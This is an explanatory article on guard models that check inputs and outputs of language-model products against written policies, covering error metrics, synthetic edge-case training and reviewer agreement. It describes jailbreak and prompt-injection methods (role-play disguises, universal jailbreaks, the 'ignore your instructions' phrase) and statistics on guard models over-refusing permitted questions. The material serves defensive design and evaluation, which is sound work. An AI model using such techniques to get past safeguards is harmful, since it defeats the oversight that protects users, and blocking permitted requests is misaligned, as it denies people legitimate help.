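# Guard models that enforce written content policies: training on generated edge cases, and false positives

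## What a guard model does and how it can be wrong

A guard model is a classifier that reads the messages going into or out of a product built on a language model and decides whether they break a written policy. It is separate from the main model, which writes the answers. The policy sets out in ordinary prose what the product must not receive or produce, along with the exceptions. Vendors and researchers also use the names guardrail, guardian model and safety classifier for much the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the usual reason for having one, defence in depth. The company trains its main models to respond safely, then adds classifiers to catch what still gets through.

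In an invented example, a bank's app includes an assistant built on a language model. The bank has given it one rule, "give no personal investment advice". A customer writes that she has 20,000 euros saved and asks whether to put all of it into the bank's technology fund. The assistant tells her to go ahead, which clearly violates the rule. Another customer asks what the bank charges for holding shares in an account, and the assistant quotes the fee, which the rule clearly permits.

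Other questions fall near the line. "What is an index fund?" is about investing, but a good answer is a definition that would be the same for every customer. Most readers of the rule would allow it after a moment's thought. "Should someone my age hold bonds?" is harder. The customer is asking about herself, though she mentions only her age, and the assistant could reply with a general account of how bonds behave or with a recommendation. Two careful compliance officers could disagree about that exchange, and the five-word rule doesn't settle it. Examples like these are called edge cases, and they cause most of the difficulty with guard models.

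### Before the main model, after it, or both

A company can place a guard model before the main model to check the user's input, or after it to check the draft answer. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, a copy of the model card for Meta's guard model Llama Guard 4, describes the trade-off. Filtering inputs stops unsafe content before the main model responds. Filtering outputs lets the main model try to respond safely to an unsafe prompt, and the guard blocks the answer only if the answer itself breaks the policy. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more. The card gives no figures and warns that other users' experience may differ.

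An input filter has to judge the bank's bond question without knowing what the assistant will say, whereas an output filter can read the reply and pass a general explanation while stopping a recommendation. The bank's rule restricts what the assistant may say in its answers, as do many of the standard rules. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), an audit of the harm categories in Llama Guard 3 and 4, classifies specialised advice, privacy and sexual content, among others, as categories that Meta defines by the model's output. If a company applies such a definition to users' messages, the guard model has to predict the assistant's answer.

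Many products check both the user's message and the model's reply. Meta's page on the first Llama Guard, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, supplies a separate prompt for each check. Amazon's hosting service Bedrock checks the input as part of the call to the main model. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, Bedrock evaluates the input against each configured policy in parallel to save time.

### What comes back, and what the product does with it

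A guard model's simplest output is a single word. Llama Guard 4 returns "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a code for the category, such as S9 for weapons of mass destruction. This label is usually based on a score. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for the previous version, defines the score as the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" as the first token (the first word or piece of a word) of its output. A threshold turns that score into a yes or a no. Other guard models can return more than a label. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can give a 0 or 1, the number of the rule that the content breaks, or a short written rationale.

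None of this decides what happens to the user. The product does that, and a company can choose among several actions. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three, which customers set separately for inputs and outputs:

- *Block* replaces the content with a prepared message.
- *Mask* swaps personal details for tags such as {NAME}, and works only with the filters for sensitive information.
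- *Detect* changes nothing and records the finding, so that a company can see how the guardrail would behave before switching it on.

Anthropic also offers rerouting. *Refusals and fallback*, part of its developer documentation, describes how a request that its classifiers decline can pass automatically to another Claude model, which answers instead.

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) uses the term "hard gating" for the common arrangement in which any label other than "safe" replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. It proposes a softer design, in which the main model receives the guard model's warning and takes it into account when writing the reply. At the bank, a warning that the bond question might call for personal advice could lead to a useful general answer instead of the fixed refusal a hard gate would return.

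The harm from a wrong flag depends heavily on the action it triggers. In detect mode, the flag adds a misleading line to a log, but in block mode, a bank customer who asks what an index fund is gets no answer.

### A block is different from a refusal

Main models are also trained to decline some requests themselves. To the customer, such a refusal looks like a block by the guard model, but the two have different causes and need different fixes.

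Anthropic's documentation distinguishes a classifier's intervention from Claude's own decision to decline, although it uses the word "refusal" for both. According to *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier intervenes, the developer's software receives a response with a special stop code, also called "refusal". When Claude itself declines, the software receives ordinary text declining the request. After a classifier intervenes, the developer has to remove or rephrase the offending turn, or clear the conversation, because continuing with the same history brings further refusals. Sending the same request to the same model again usually fails too, so Anthropic recommends retrying on a different one. Automatic rerouting to another model happens only when a classifier intervenes, not when Claude declines in its own words.

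Suppose the bank finds that customers can't get an explanation of index funds. If the guard model is blocking the question, the bank can clarify the policy, correct the guard model's training examples or raise the threshold. If the main model is declining to answer, those changes won't help, and the bank needs to rewrite the assistant's instructions or choose another main model. A team can easily miss the problem. For example, Anthropic returns classifier refusals with the status code for success, so a dashboard that counts only errors won't include them.

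Over-refusal means a product's failure to answer permitted requests, whichever component is responsible. A complaint that "the AI won't answer" is therefore weak evidence about guard models until someone has checked which component caused the refusal. Anthropic's classifiers are known to be one source of over-refusal, because Anthropic tells developers that harmless work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning can trigger them.

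### Why a general list of harms is not enough

The best-known example of a company-specific failure involves Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that travellers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. The airline's policy page ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada declined to pay. It later argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected that argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

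No standard list of harms covers a polite, well-meant but mistaken sentence about refunds. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025), which presents a guard model that takes its rules from the user, cites the case to make this point. It also gives examples where a general list would block too much. A medical assistant has to discuss anatomy while avoiding sexual content, and an assistant that retrieves news articles has to be able to discuss the violence in them.

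The often-cited Air Canada case shows that companies are held responsible for harms particular to their business, but it doesn't show that a guard model would have prevented this one. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and a guard model would have needed the actual refund terms in its policy to catch the error without blocking correct answers. A blunter rule, such as "promise no refunds", would have caught the error but also blocked every correct explanation of when Air Canada does give refunds.

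### Three types of guard model

Guard models differ in where the policy comes from and in what a company must do to change it.

A **fixed-category guard model** learns a set list of harms chosen by its maker. Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025, has fourteen categories, from violent crimes to abuse of code interpreters. One of them, S6, covers "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice". It overlaps with the bank's rule but doesn't explicitly separate personal from general advice, and it includes medicine and law, for which the bank wrote no rule. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* suggests a banking application that blocks *illegal* investment advice, which differs from both S6 and the bank's rule.

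The first Llama Guard appeared in 2023. Users could write new categories into its prompt, but Hoover and colleagues judge that it adapted poorly to subjects far from toxicity. Groq's *Model Deprecation* records that the hosting company replaced Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 4 in June 2025, then shut down Llama Guard 4 on 5 March 2026 and pointed customers to gpt-oss-safeguard, which has no built-in list of categories.

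A **policy-specific guard model** learns one company's policy, and the company has to retrain it when the policy changes. A current example is in Opal, an assistant from the marketing-software firm Optimizely. According to Optimizely's *Create and train an input guardrail*, a customer types a rule in plain language, the software generates example messages labeled Blocked or Allowed, and a classifier trains on them in several minutes. If the customer corrects any examples, the classifier has to be trained again. Dynamo AI sells a similar product that checks both inputs and outputs. Microsoft also has one, and training takes roughly five to ten hours according to its *Quickstart*.

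A **policy-reading guard model** receives the policy text along with each message and is meant to apply whatever the text says. In gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, the developer puts the policy in the system message and the content to judge in the user message. OpenAI contrasts this with the older method, in which "the classifier never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from labelled examples. The model in *AdaGuard* (September 2026) similarly takes a numbered list of rules and a record of an interaction, and returns an analysis followed by the rules that the interaction broke. What each number means depends on the list supplied, whereas S6 in Llama Guard 4 always stands for specialised advice.

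If the bank decides that the bond question is fine after all, it can edit a sentence in the policy if it uses a policy-reading guard model. With a policy-specific model, it has to relabel some examples and retrain, and with a fixed-category model it can do little. This flexibility is the main attraction of policy-reading models, provided they follow the edited sentence. However, OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that they run faster and cost less. OpenAI combines the approaches, using small classifiers to pick out content in a risky area and a slower policy-reading model to judge it.

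The types are also becoming less distinct. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) sorts eleven moderation systems by how they take in a policy. It places Llama Guard 4 somewhere in the middle, as a model with its own categories that users can partly redirect through the prompt. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) describes a single model with a standard mode that uses a fixed list and a custom mode that accepts the developer's own policy.

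### Counting the errors

Suppose the bank's compliance team reads 200 exchanges with the assistant and decides that 40 broke the rule and 160 did not. It then looks at what the guard model did with each of them. (These numbers are invented too.)

| | Guard model flags it | Guard model lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Violation** (40) | 30 caught, such as "yes, put it all in the technology fund" | 10 missed violations, such as a fund recommendation phrased as a friendly anecdote |
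| **Permitted** (160) | 20 false positives, such as the definition of an index fund | 140 correctly passed, such as the account fee |

The standard measures all come from these four cells.

- **Recall** is the share of violations that the guard model catches: 30 of 40, or 75%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged exchanges that really are violations: 30 of 50, or 60%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of permitted exchanges that the guard model wrongly flags: 20 of 160, or 12.5%.
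- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 67%.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse. Both count the same 20 mistakes, but precision compares them with everything the model flagged, while the false positive rate compares them with everything the policy permits. A guard model can look good on one and bad on the other, depending on the threshold and on the base rate, which is the share of all messages that are violations. F1 leaves out the 140 correctly passed exchanges, so a single F1 score is a poor guide to how often ordinary customers are blocked.

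Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 69%, a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61% when it filters English outputs in Meta's own test set. Those figures imply a precision of about 55%, which would make nearly half the flags in that test false. The estimate is rough because Meta averages over thirteen categories. On seven other languages, the false positive rate falls to 3%, but recall also falls to 43%, so the model misses more than half of the violations.

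All of these numbers also depend on the people who supplied the labels. Suppose ten of the bank's 20 false positives were replies to the bond question, and the compliance team decides, after an argument, that those replies were personal advice after all. They move from the bottom row of the table to the top. Without any change to the guard model, recall, precision and F1 all rise to 80%, and the false positive rate drops to about 7%.

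## How companies turn a policy into training examples, by their own account

A policy-specific guard model learns from labelled examples, and a company with a new policy has hardly any. The bank can quickly write its rule against personal investment advice, but finding several hundred conversations where the assistant broke it is much harder, and before the launch there are no conversations to search. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, describe the same shortage at JPMorgan Chase, where they build guard models for the company's own applications. They could take harmless questions from the logs but had too few violations, and they consider it often infeasible to have people label enough data for training.

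Companies commonly use a large language model to generate synthetic examples from the policy, then train a much smaller model on them. Most of what outsiders know about this process comes from the companies' own product guides, blog posts and research papers.

### From policy text to trained model at Dynamo AI

Dynamo AI launched DynamoGuard in January 2024, and Lin (2024) described the workflow in the announcement, *DynamoGuard*. A compliance team writes out its policy in plain language or pastes in an existing document. A technique the company calls Automatic Policy Optimization then generates example interactions near the boundary between what the policy allows and forbids, and the team edits or rejects them. DynamoGuard fine-tunes a small guard model on the reviewed examples, meaning that it further trains an existing language model for this one task. The customer connects the guard model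 to its product, and the compliance team monitors the model's decisions on a dashboard and keeps tuning.

In its guide *How to Create Policy Guardrails*, Dynamo AI asks customers for a description that defines the key terms, a use case such as a financial services call centre, and five to ten allowed behaviours plus five to ten disallowed ones. It also recommends writing different policies for inputs and outputs, because a request for advice reads differently from the advice itself. The bank's five-word rule would grow to about a page. The bank would have to write down that recommending a fund to a customer is disallowed and that defining a financial term is allowed, and it would have to decide the bond question before training began.

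Dynamo AI wants some of the allowed behaviours to "skirt the line". Its example is a rule against tax advice. The assistant may mention the date taxes are due but may not advise a particular person to file by a certain date.

DynamoGuard writes the examples in two rounds. It first writes a few edge cases, and the person who wrote the policy marks each as compliant or noncompliant. It then writes the full training set, about 1,000 examples, which the customer can inspect and relabel before training starts (see the next section). If the bank later adds or rewrites a behaviour, retraining requires newly generated data.

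In the launch announcement, Lin described the generated edge cases only as violations. According to Dynamo AI's guide, however, customers must mark equal numbers of compliant and noncompliant examples before the software will proceed. The company adds in the guide that a guard model can't learn to separate the two unless the policy describes normal, permitted use.

For a guard model that checks inputs, Dynamo AI sorts the generated data into four types. The examples here are invented messages to the bank, whose rule for inputs is to block requests for personal investment advice.

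| Type | What it adds to the training set | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Questions that the product expects to get | "What does it cost to move my shares to another bank?" (permitted) |
| Borderline | Questions close to the line | "How do people usually split their savings between shares and bonds near retirement?" (permitted, because it asks about people in general) |
| Diverse | Unusual wording, tone or subject matter | "got 5k doing nothing lol, tech fund y/n" (violation) |
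| Jailbreak | Attempts to trick the model | A prohibited request in disguise, for instance inside a story or a role-play |

Ahlawat (2025), in *Inside Foundation Guardrails*, gives a similar list for the ready-made guard models that Dynamo AI also sells, and adds adversarial examples that probe the policy's boundaries. The company says its generator imitates people with every degree of bad intent, from naive customers who break a policy without meaning to, to deliberate attackers. Naive customers probably matter more to a bank, since most people who ask an assistant where to put their savings don't know that a rule forbids an answer.

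For a guard model that checks outputs, the types are aligned, jailbreak and neutral. Judging by the names, aligned replies follow the policy, jailbreak replies are ones an attacker has coaxed out of the assistant, and neutral replies, such as one giving the bank's opening hours, have little to do with the policy.

### The error rates that Dynamo AI has published

None of this shows how often the finished guard model is wrong, and neither do the several performance figures Dynamo AI has published. At the launch, Lin claimed a two- to threefold improvement over leading language models in detecting prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override a model's instructions, but gave no error rates. A second post by Lin (2024), also titled *DynamoGuard*, reports an F1 of about 90% on 500 prompts, half safe and half unsafe, which people had labelled by majority vote. That test covered harmful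 content in general, not any customer's policy.

Ahlawat comes closest to giving a useful number. Dynamo AI's ready-made guard models reach an average F1 of 0.94, with false positive rates under 10%, on benchmarks the company's staff assembled. A guard model in that range could still block almost one in ten of the permitted messages in the benchmark. The range also partly reflects the company's release rule, since Dynamo AI releases a ready-made model only if its false positive rate is below 10%, and the average leaves out any that failed. A customer who writes a policy and trains a guard model on it the next day has no such test, and no specialist staff who have already researched the policy and tried to break the model.

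Dynamo AI doesn't appear to have published a false positive rate or recall for guard models trained on customers' own policies. It tells customers to measure both themselves. Its *How to Evaluate Guardrails* recommends at least 100 labelled examples, and warns that security teams tend to prioritize recall and annoy users with false alarms. With only 100 examples, the measured rates are imprecise. If 50 of the examples are permitted and the guard model wrongly flags three, the measured false positive rate is 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

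Other vendors publish less. Alice, which sells a product called WonderFence, asks for a policy and a few labelled examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, then trains a detector within hours on its own collection of real attacks. Issacharoff (2026), in *Introducing Guardrails Trained for Your Policies*, promises "accurate policy detection without overreach or false positives" but gives no figures to support this. A collection of attacks seems unlikely to teach a model what a bank's customers are allowed to ask, so the model presumably has to learn that from the customer's few examples.

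Documents like these are decent evidence of procedure, because customers would soon notice if a vendor wrongly described what to type in, roughly how many examples the software writes or when the model needs retraining. They are no evidence that the procedure works, which someone would have to test by counting errors on examples the vendor didn't choose.

### Why permitted near misses matter

Dynamo AI's advice about behaviours that skirt the line is sound, because a guard model trained only on clear cases can learn the wrong rule. Suppose the bank trains its model on 500 violations, all requests for investment advice, and 500 permitted messages about lost cards, overdrafts and opening hours. The model can label all 1,000 correctly by flagging every message that mentions investments. Training rewards only correct labels, and the bank's real rule would score no better on these examples. A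 model that learns the cruder rule will block permitted questions such as "What is an index fund?"

The bank may not find this gap through its own tests, either. If it sets aside 100 of the generated examples for testing, those have the same gap, and the guard model gets a perfect score.

A *near miss* is a permitted example that closely resembles a violation. When the training set includes the index-fund question and the question about the fee for holding shares, both labelled as permitted, the crude rule misclassifies them, and the model has to learn another way to distinguish "what is this fund?" from "should I buy this fund?".

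Researchers have found that some guard models take this kind of shortcut. *InjecGuard* (2024) examined models built to detect prompt injection, where attackers often write some version of "ignore your instructions". Both ProtectAI's detector and Meta's Prompt-Guard labelled a harmless sentence as malicious when it contained the word "ignore". An analysis of how heavily the ProtectAI model weighed each word showed that it gave "ignore" highly disproportionate weight.

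*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) compares a trained guard model with an untrained one. The experiment kept the sensitive keywords in a message fixed and changed the words around them, so that some messages were harmless enquiries and others were attacks. The untrained model put the probability of a violation above 0.88 for both kinds. The trained model put it at about 0.003 for the harmless enquiries and 0.992 for the attacks. Of 238 permitted messages, the untrained model wrongly flagged 85 and the trained model flagged one. The test messages came from the same domain as the training data, so the gap would probably be smaller in other domains. The comparison shows that training can stop a model from relying on keywords, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training on near misses.

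Another way to break the shortcut is to keep the message and change the policy. In *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) found that policy-reading guard models overfit the policies they saw in training. To fix this, they had a language model edit the policy so that a previously permitted message became a violation, then trained the guard model on both versions. A model that has only memorised which messages are bad gets one of the two wrong. This doesn't help a policy-specific guard model, which never receives the policy, so its training examples have to include the near misses.

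### Anthropic's two lists

Anthropic described what its policy permits in unusual detail. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained guard models to stop jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that get a model to give information it would normally withhold. They were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, each of which works on nearly every question in a field, because someone without training could use one to get help with every step of making a weapon. Their policy, which they call a constitution, is a set of rules in ordinary language that lists both harmful and harmless categories of content.

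The paper prints the constitution for a version that covers only chemical weapons. The harmful list is short. It covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, along with ways of getting around export controls and supplier checks. The harmless list is much longer and has three parts:

- *Harmless chemistry*, such as the chemistry of baking, the colours of fireworks and school laboratory procedures. It also includes very basic or vague information about chemical weapons themselves.
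- *Harmful content that isn't chemistry*, such as phishing scams and insider trading. These count as harmless here because this guard model has one job, and catching fraud isn't part of it.
- *Harmless content that isn't chemistry*, such as gardening advice and making a sandwich.

Some entries in the last group share terms with the harmful list, which includes purification, scaling up, laboratory access and release systems, all in connection with chemical weapons. The entries in the last group include the purification of natural gas, scaling up agricultural production, getting into a college laboratory and developing "release systems for a computer program". They seem intended to keep the model from learning to flag a word such as "purification" wherever it occurs.

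A language model uses the constitution to write questions that span the categories, and then writes harmful and harmless answers to each question. Sharma and colleagues use a "helpful-only" model for this, one trained to answer everything, because an ordinary model would decline to write half of the data. A second model removes any remaining refusals. The software then creates more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. Finally, the team adds harmless material that it collected from contractors. The team trains one guard model on inputs and another on outputs. The output model scores the reply as the main model writes it, so it can stop a bad answer partway through.

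The first version blocked far too much. Sharma and colleagues report the following figures for real traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product:

| Version | Subject of the constitution | Effect on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% refused |
| Improved method | The same | False positive rate of about 1.74% |
| Improved method, separate system | Chemical weapons only | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |

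The top two rows are the fair comparison, and they show a large fall, from 44% to 1.74%. The bottom row isn't a further improvement, because it has a narrower constitution and counts only the refusals that the guard models added to those Claude already made. On the 5,000 sampled conversations, its 0.38 points comes to about 19 extra refusals.

Some of that fall was easy to achieve because the team had deliberately set the prototype to block aggressively before inviting outsiders to attack it. The outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found a universal jailbreak. The improved version did better than the prototype against a replayed sample of those attacks, but nobody had designed an attack specifically for the improved version.

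Sharma and colleagues also made several changes at once, so the fall in refusals can't be credited to permitted examples alone. They expanded the list of harmless categories, reset the thresholds, generated more varied data and built the guard models on a smaller language model. A separate experiment on the chemical-weapons version gives better evidence. They retrained the guard models without the data from the harmless list, but kept the general pool of harmless material. Including the list's data improved robustness, the share of attacks caught, by more than 40%.

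Training on permitted examples can help a guard model catch more attacks at a fixed false positive rate, which is how Sharma and colleagues compare their guard models. If a model confuses baking with nerve agents, it can keep false positives down only with a higher threshold, which lets more attacks through. The researchers also found that removing any one of the three parts of the harmless list hurt performance, especially for the guard model that checks outputs. No single part mattered most for both guard models. This suggests that a guard model needs plainly unrelated permitted content as well as near misses.

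Even the improved system had trouble close to its subject. On 1,000 real chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, Claude itself declined 3.6% and the guard models blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. On chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, the false positive rate was 1.5%. On GPQA, which has much harder science questions, it was 26%. A chemist with a difficult and legitimate question was therefore far more likely to hit the guard model than the Claude.ai average suggests. Sharma and colleagues blame the guard model's limited grasp of technical chemistry, and found that larger guard models generally made fewer of these mistakes. (Later versions of Anthropic's classifiers come up in the section on deployed products.)

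The paper also advises checking that benign training examples don't come too close to the policy boundary. For the prototype, the team had added examples from automated red teaming, in which one language model invents attacks to test another. They left this data out of the chemical-weapons version because the supposedly benign examples were so similar to the harmful categories that they made the training data noisy. Near misses are useful only when they are labelled correctly. Dynamo AI wants customers to write behaviours that skirt the line, but in its process a person who knows the policy can check the labels. When a machine produces thousands of near misses and nobody reads them, some of those labelled benign will really be violations, and the guard model learns to let them through.

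### Poly-Guard's rewritten violations

A simpler way to get near misses is to start from violations and rewrite them. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale to build a benchmark rather than a product, but the data would also work for training. A later section gives existing guard models' scores on the benchmark.

The work starts from more than 150 real policies in eight areas, including finance, law, education and social media. A software agent finds the documents online, works through each from its table of contents and follows the cross-references. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then extracts over 1,000 individual rules and groups them into more than 400 risk categories.

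For each rule, a language model with weak safety training writes examples that break it. A further prompt "detoxifies" each example, keeping the topic but reversing the intent so that the new version complies with the rule. Applied to the bank's rule, the method might give this pair:

- *Violation:* "I've got 20,000 euros saved. Tell me which of your funds to put it in."
- *Rewritten as permitted:* "I've got 20,000 euros saved. Where can I read about the fees and risks of your funds?"

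Both messages mention the savings, the amount and the funds, so a model can't use any of these to tell the messages apart. Only one message asks for a recommendation, which is the subject of the bank's rule. Kang and colleagues then turn both kinds of example into statements, questions and longer conversations in which the intent emerges gradually. The final dataset has more than 100,000 items.

Pairing takes little effort and gives every rule its own near misses. The rules that Kang and colleagues extract are restrictions, and a language model writes the permitted example by turning a bad intention into a good one. This method is likely to miss the many real exceptions that have nothing to do with intent, a weakness that Anthropic's and Dynamo AI's lists avoid. For example, the bank's policy might let the assistant repeat the recommendation in a customer's signed advisory report. A request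 to repeat it looks just like a request for advice, and the intention behind it may be the same. A model that only reverses intent is unlikely to come up with that case, so someone has to take it from the policy.

Reversing the intent can also create false positives if the rewritten message is full of polite phrases such as "where can I read about". The guard model may learn to rely on those phrases, and could then block a customer who asks a permitted question bluntly.

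### Fence checks for realism and leaves compliance unchecked

Lakara and colleagues worry about a different fault, that synthetic data often doesn't sound like real customers. Fence, their method at JPMorgan, uses an idea from an older image-generation technique, in which one network makes fake images and another is trained to detect them.

A large language model, the *generator*, receives a definition of the guard model's task and some real, harmless customer queries. It writes violations, either from scratch or by altering the real queries. A separate language model, the *discriminator*, compares a real query with a synthetic one, predicts which is synthetic and explains why. An *optimizer* collects the explanations and rewrites the generator's prompt, removing whatever made the synthetic queries detectable and keeping whatever made them pass as real. The loop repeats until the optimizer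 finds little left to improve or reaches a set limit.

The discriminator classifies queries by whether they sound real, regardless of whether they break the policy. When Lakara and colleagues tried improving both the generator's and the discriminator's prompts, the discriminator's instructions gradually changed from spotting synthetic text to spotting harmful text. Every synthetic query in their data was a violation and every real one was harmless, so spotting harmful text also separated synthetic queries from real ones. They eventually froze the discriminator's prompt.

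Because of the same coincidence, the guard model could get nearly every training label right by learning to flag anything that sounds machine-written. More realistic violations remove that clue, which may be a large part of why the method helps. In a test on real queries labelled by people, a guard model for off-topic questions got a macro F1 of 0.66 after training on data from the full loop, against 0.45 with data from a single pass of the generator. (Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for violations and for permitted queries.) For prompt injection the gain was smaller, from 0.86 to 0.92.

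Fence generates no permitted examples, though. The permitted half of its training set consists of real queries picked at random, which include near misses only if customers happen to ask them. The generator may also add mislabeled near misses, because when it alters a harmless query, the new version counts as a violation even if the change was too slight to break the policy. *BARRED* (2026), covered in the section on controlled experiments, addresses this risk by having several models debate the label of each generated edge case.

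Lakara and colleagues don't report false positive rates, but one can estimate the rate for the off-topic guard model, which screens questions to a chatbot about cash management. Of the 200 test queries, 154 were permitted and 46 were off-topic. The guard model's accuracy was 0.76, slightly worse than the 0.77 it would have got by letting every query through. Few combinations of errors fit both this accuracy and the model's macro F1. Allowing for rounding, the model must have caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 permitted ones, which gives a recall of just under half and a false positive rate of about 16%.

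The task was evidently hard, since even GPT-5.2, a far larger model working from a written prompt, had an accuracy of 0.72 and a macro F1 of only 0.45. The prompt-injection guard model did much better, with an accuracy of 0.95, perhaps because attempts to hijack a chatbot look less like ordinary questions. An off-topic question to a cash-management chatbot can be about money, banking and accounts, just like a permitted one, and Fence includes no deliberately written permitted examples to help the guard model learn the difference.

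## How reviewers correct edge cases and clarify the policy

Software can mislabel the edge cases it generates, so companies ask people to check the doubtful ones. These reviewers correct labels and notice when the policy is unclear. Noticing an unclear policy probably matters more, because it will keep causing wrong labels no matter how many a reviewer fixes.

### The review step in DynamoGuard

DynamoGuard's customers review the generated data in two rounds. They start with the small batch of edge cases, which they can label, edit or reject, and then review the full training set.

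Dynamo AI tells reviewers to apply the policy as written, even if they would have preferred a different one. Its guide says they should be able to name the disallowed behaviour that a noncompliant example matches, or the allowed behaviour that a compliant one matches. If nothing on either list fits, the policy probably has a gap, and the reviewer should amend it. A topic that the software repeatedly mislabels may also point to a gap.

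Lin assigns this job to the compliance team, while the guide assigns the first round to whoever wrote the policy definition. That person knows what the policy is supposed to mean, which helps with hard cases but may make gaps harder to spot, since an author can easily read the intended meaning into a sentence that doesn't express it.

Dynamo AI recommends reviewing as many of the 1,000 training examples as possible, but the guide's time estimates suggest that compliance experts will see little of the data. For each guard model, someone from the product or technology team spends about two hours a week for four weeks overseeing the work, while specialists in risk, security or law share two hours in total. If the specialists spent all of that time on the training examples, they would have about seven seconds for each.

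A single decision can still have a large effect. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the untrained guard model gives a harmless reply about bonds a violation score of 0.6. The reviewer labels the reply as permitted, and training adjusts the model to score it lower. Replies with similar wording get lower scores too, because the model judges them by many of the same features. One label among 1,000 moves these scores only a little. But Dynamo AI says the first round shapes the training data, so a decision made there, including a mistaken one, could reappear in dozens of generated examples.

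### Two reviewers disagree about bonds

Suppose the bank is training a guard model for outputs. In one edge case, a customer asks, "Should someone my age hold bonds?" The assistant replies that many people hold more bonds as they near retirement, because bond prices usually swing less than share prices.

Two compliance officers, Marta and Jonas, read the exchange. Marta marks it noncompliant because the customer asked about her own situation and will take the reply as an answer about it. Jonas marks it compliant because the reply contains only general facts. Both labels pass Dynamo AI's check. Marta can point to the disallowed behaviour "recommending an investment to a customer", and Jonas to the allowed behaviour "explaining how a kind of investment works". The policy lists both behaviours but doesn't specify which applies here.

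They could let the senior officer decide and move on. The training set would then have a label for this exchange, but the next one like it might get the opposite label from whoever happened to read it. Instead they add an exception to the list of allowed behaviours:

> A reply may describe how a type of investment behaves, or what people in general do, even if the customer asks about her own situation, as long as it doesn't tell her what to do.

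The new wording permits the disputed reply and still prohibits "At 58 you should have half your savings in bonds." Jonas then looks for a loophole and comes up with "Most customers your age choose our bond fund." This describes what people in general do, but it is obviously a sales pitch, so they add that the reply must not name a product.

This argument takes the bank perhaps half an hour. After the launch it would take longer, because the bank would have to retrain the guard model.

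Some gaps appear only once a guard model is in use, so Dynamo AI advises customers to have a team read the model's logged decisions and look for patterns in those the team disagrees with. Its guide uses the example of a rule against financial advice, where the guard model misses advice about insurance and advice in an informal tone. The insurance cases show a gap in the policy, because no listed behaviour mentions insurance. The cases with an informal tone need only more training examples, because the policy already covers them.

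### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Before training on anybody's labels, the bank can test whether its policy is clear enough for two people to apply it the same way. Marta and Jonas each label the same 100 exchanges without conferring. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Jonas: violation | Jonas: permitted |
|---|---|---|
| **Marta: violation** | 12 | 8 |
| **Marta: permitted** | 4 | 76 |

The two reviewers agree on 88 of the 100 exchanges. But most of the exchanges are harmless, so two people who guessed "permitted" most of the time would also agree often. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each reviewer had assigned the same number of each label at random.

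Marta flags 20% of the exchanges and Jonas flags 16%. By chance, both would flag 0.20 × 0.16, or 3.2%, and both would pass 0.80 × 0.84, or 67.2%. Expected agreement is therefore 70.4%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the reviewers actually fill:

(0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) = 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the 100 exchanges had been edge cases, with each reviewer flagging half of them, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

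*CourtGuard* (2026) shows this effect in real data. Three people used a published safety policy from the industry consortium MLCommons to label model responses to several kinds of jailbreak. The paper reports *Fleiss' kappa*, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers. The reviewers were unanimous on 92% of responses to one family of attacks, called DAN, yet kappa was only 0.527. On responses to another family, GCG, they were unanimous 80% of the time and kappa was 0.725. These figures imply that about 94% of all the DAN labels were the same, so reviewers would often have agreed by chance, while the GCG labels were split roughly 60 to 40.

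Neither statistic shows whether the reviewers are right. If Marta and Jonas misread the policy in the same way, their kappa is 1. A single reviewer is also an unreliable standard. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that estimates how much content on a platform breaks its policies, and finds that a majority vote of three people differs measurably from one person's review.

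Kappa also gives no clue to why people disagree. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes:

- *Mistakes about the task.* Marta might flag an exchange because the customer asked for advice, although the assistant declined to give any. She needs clearer instructions.
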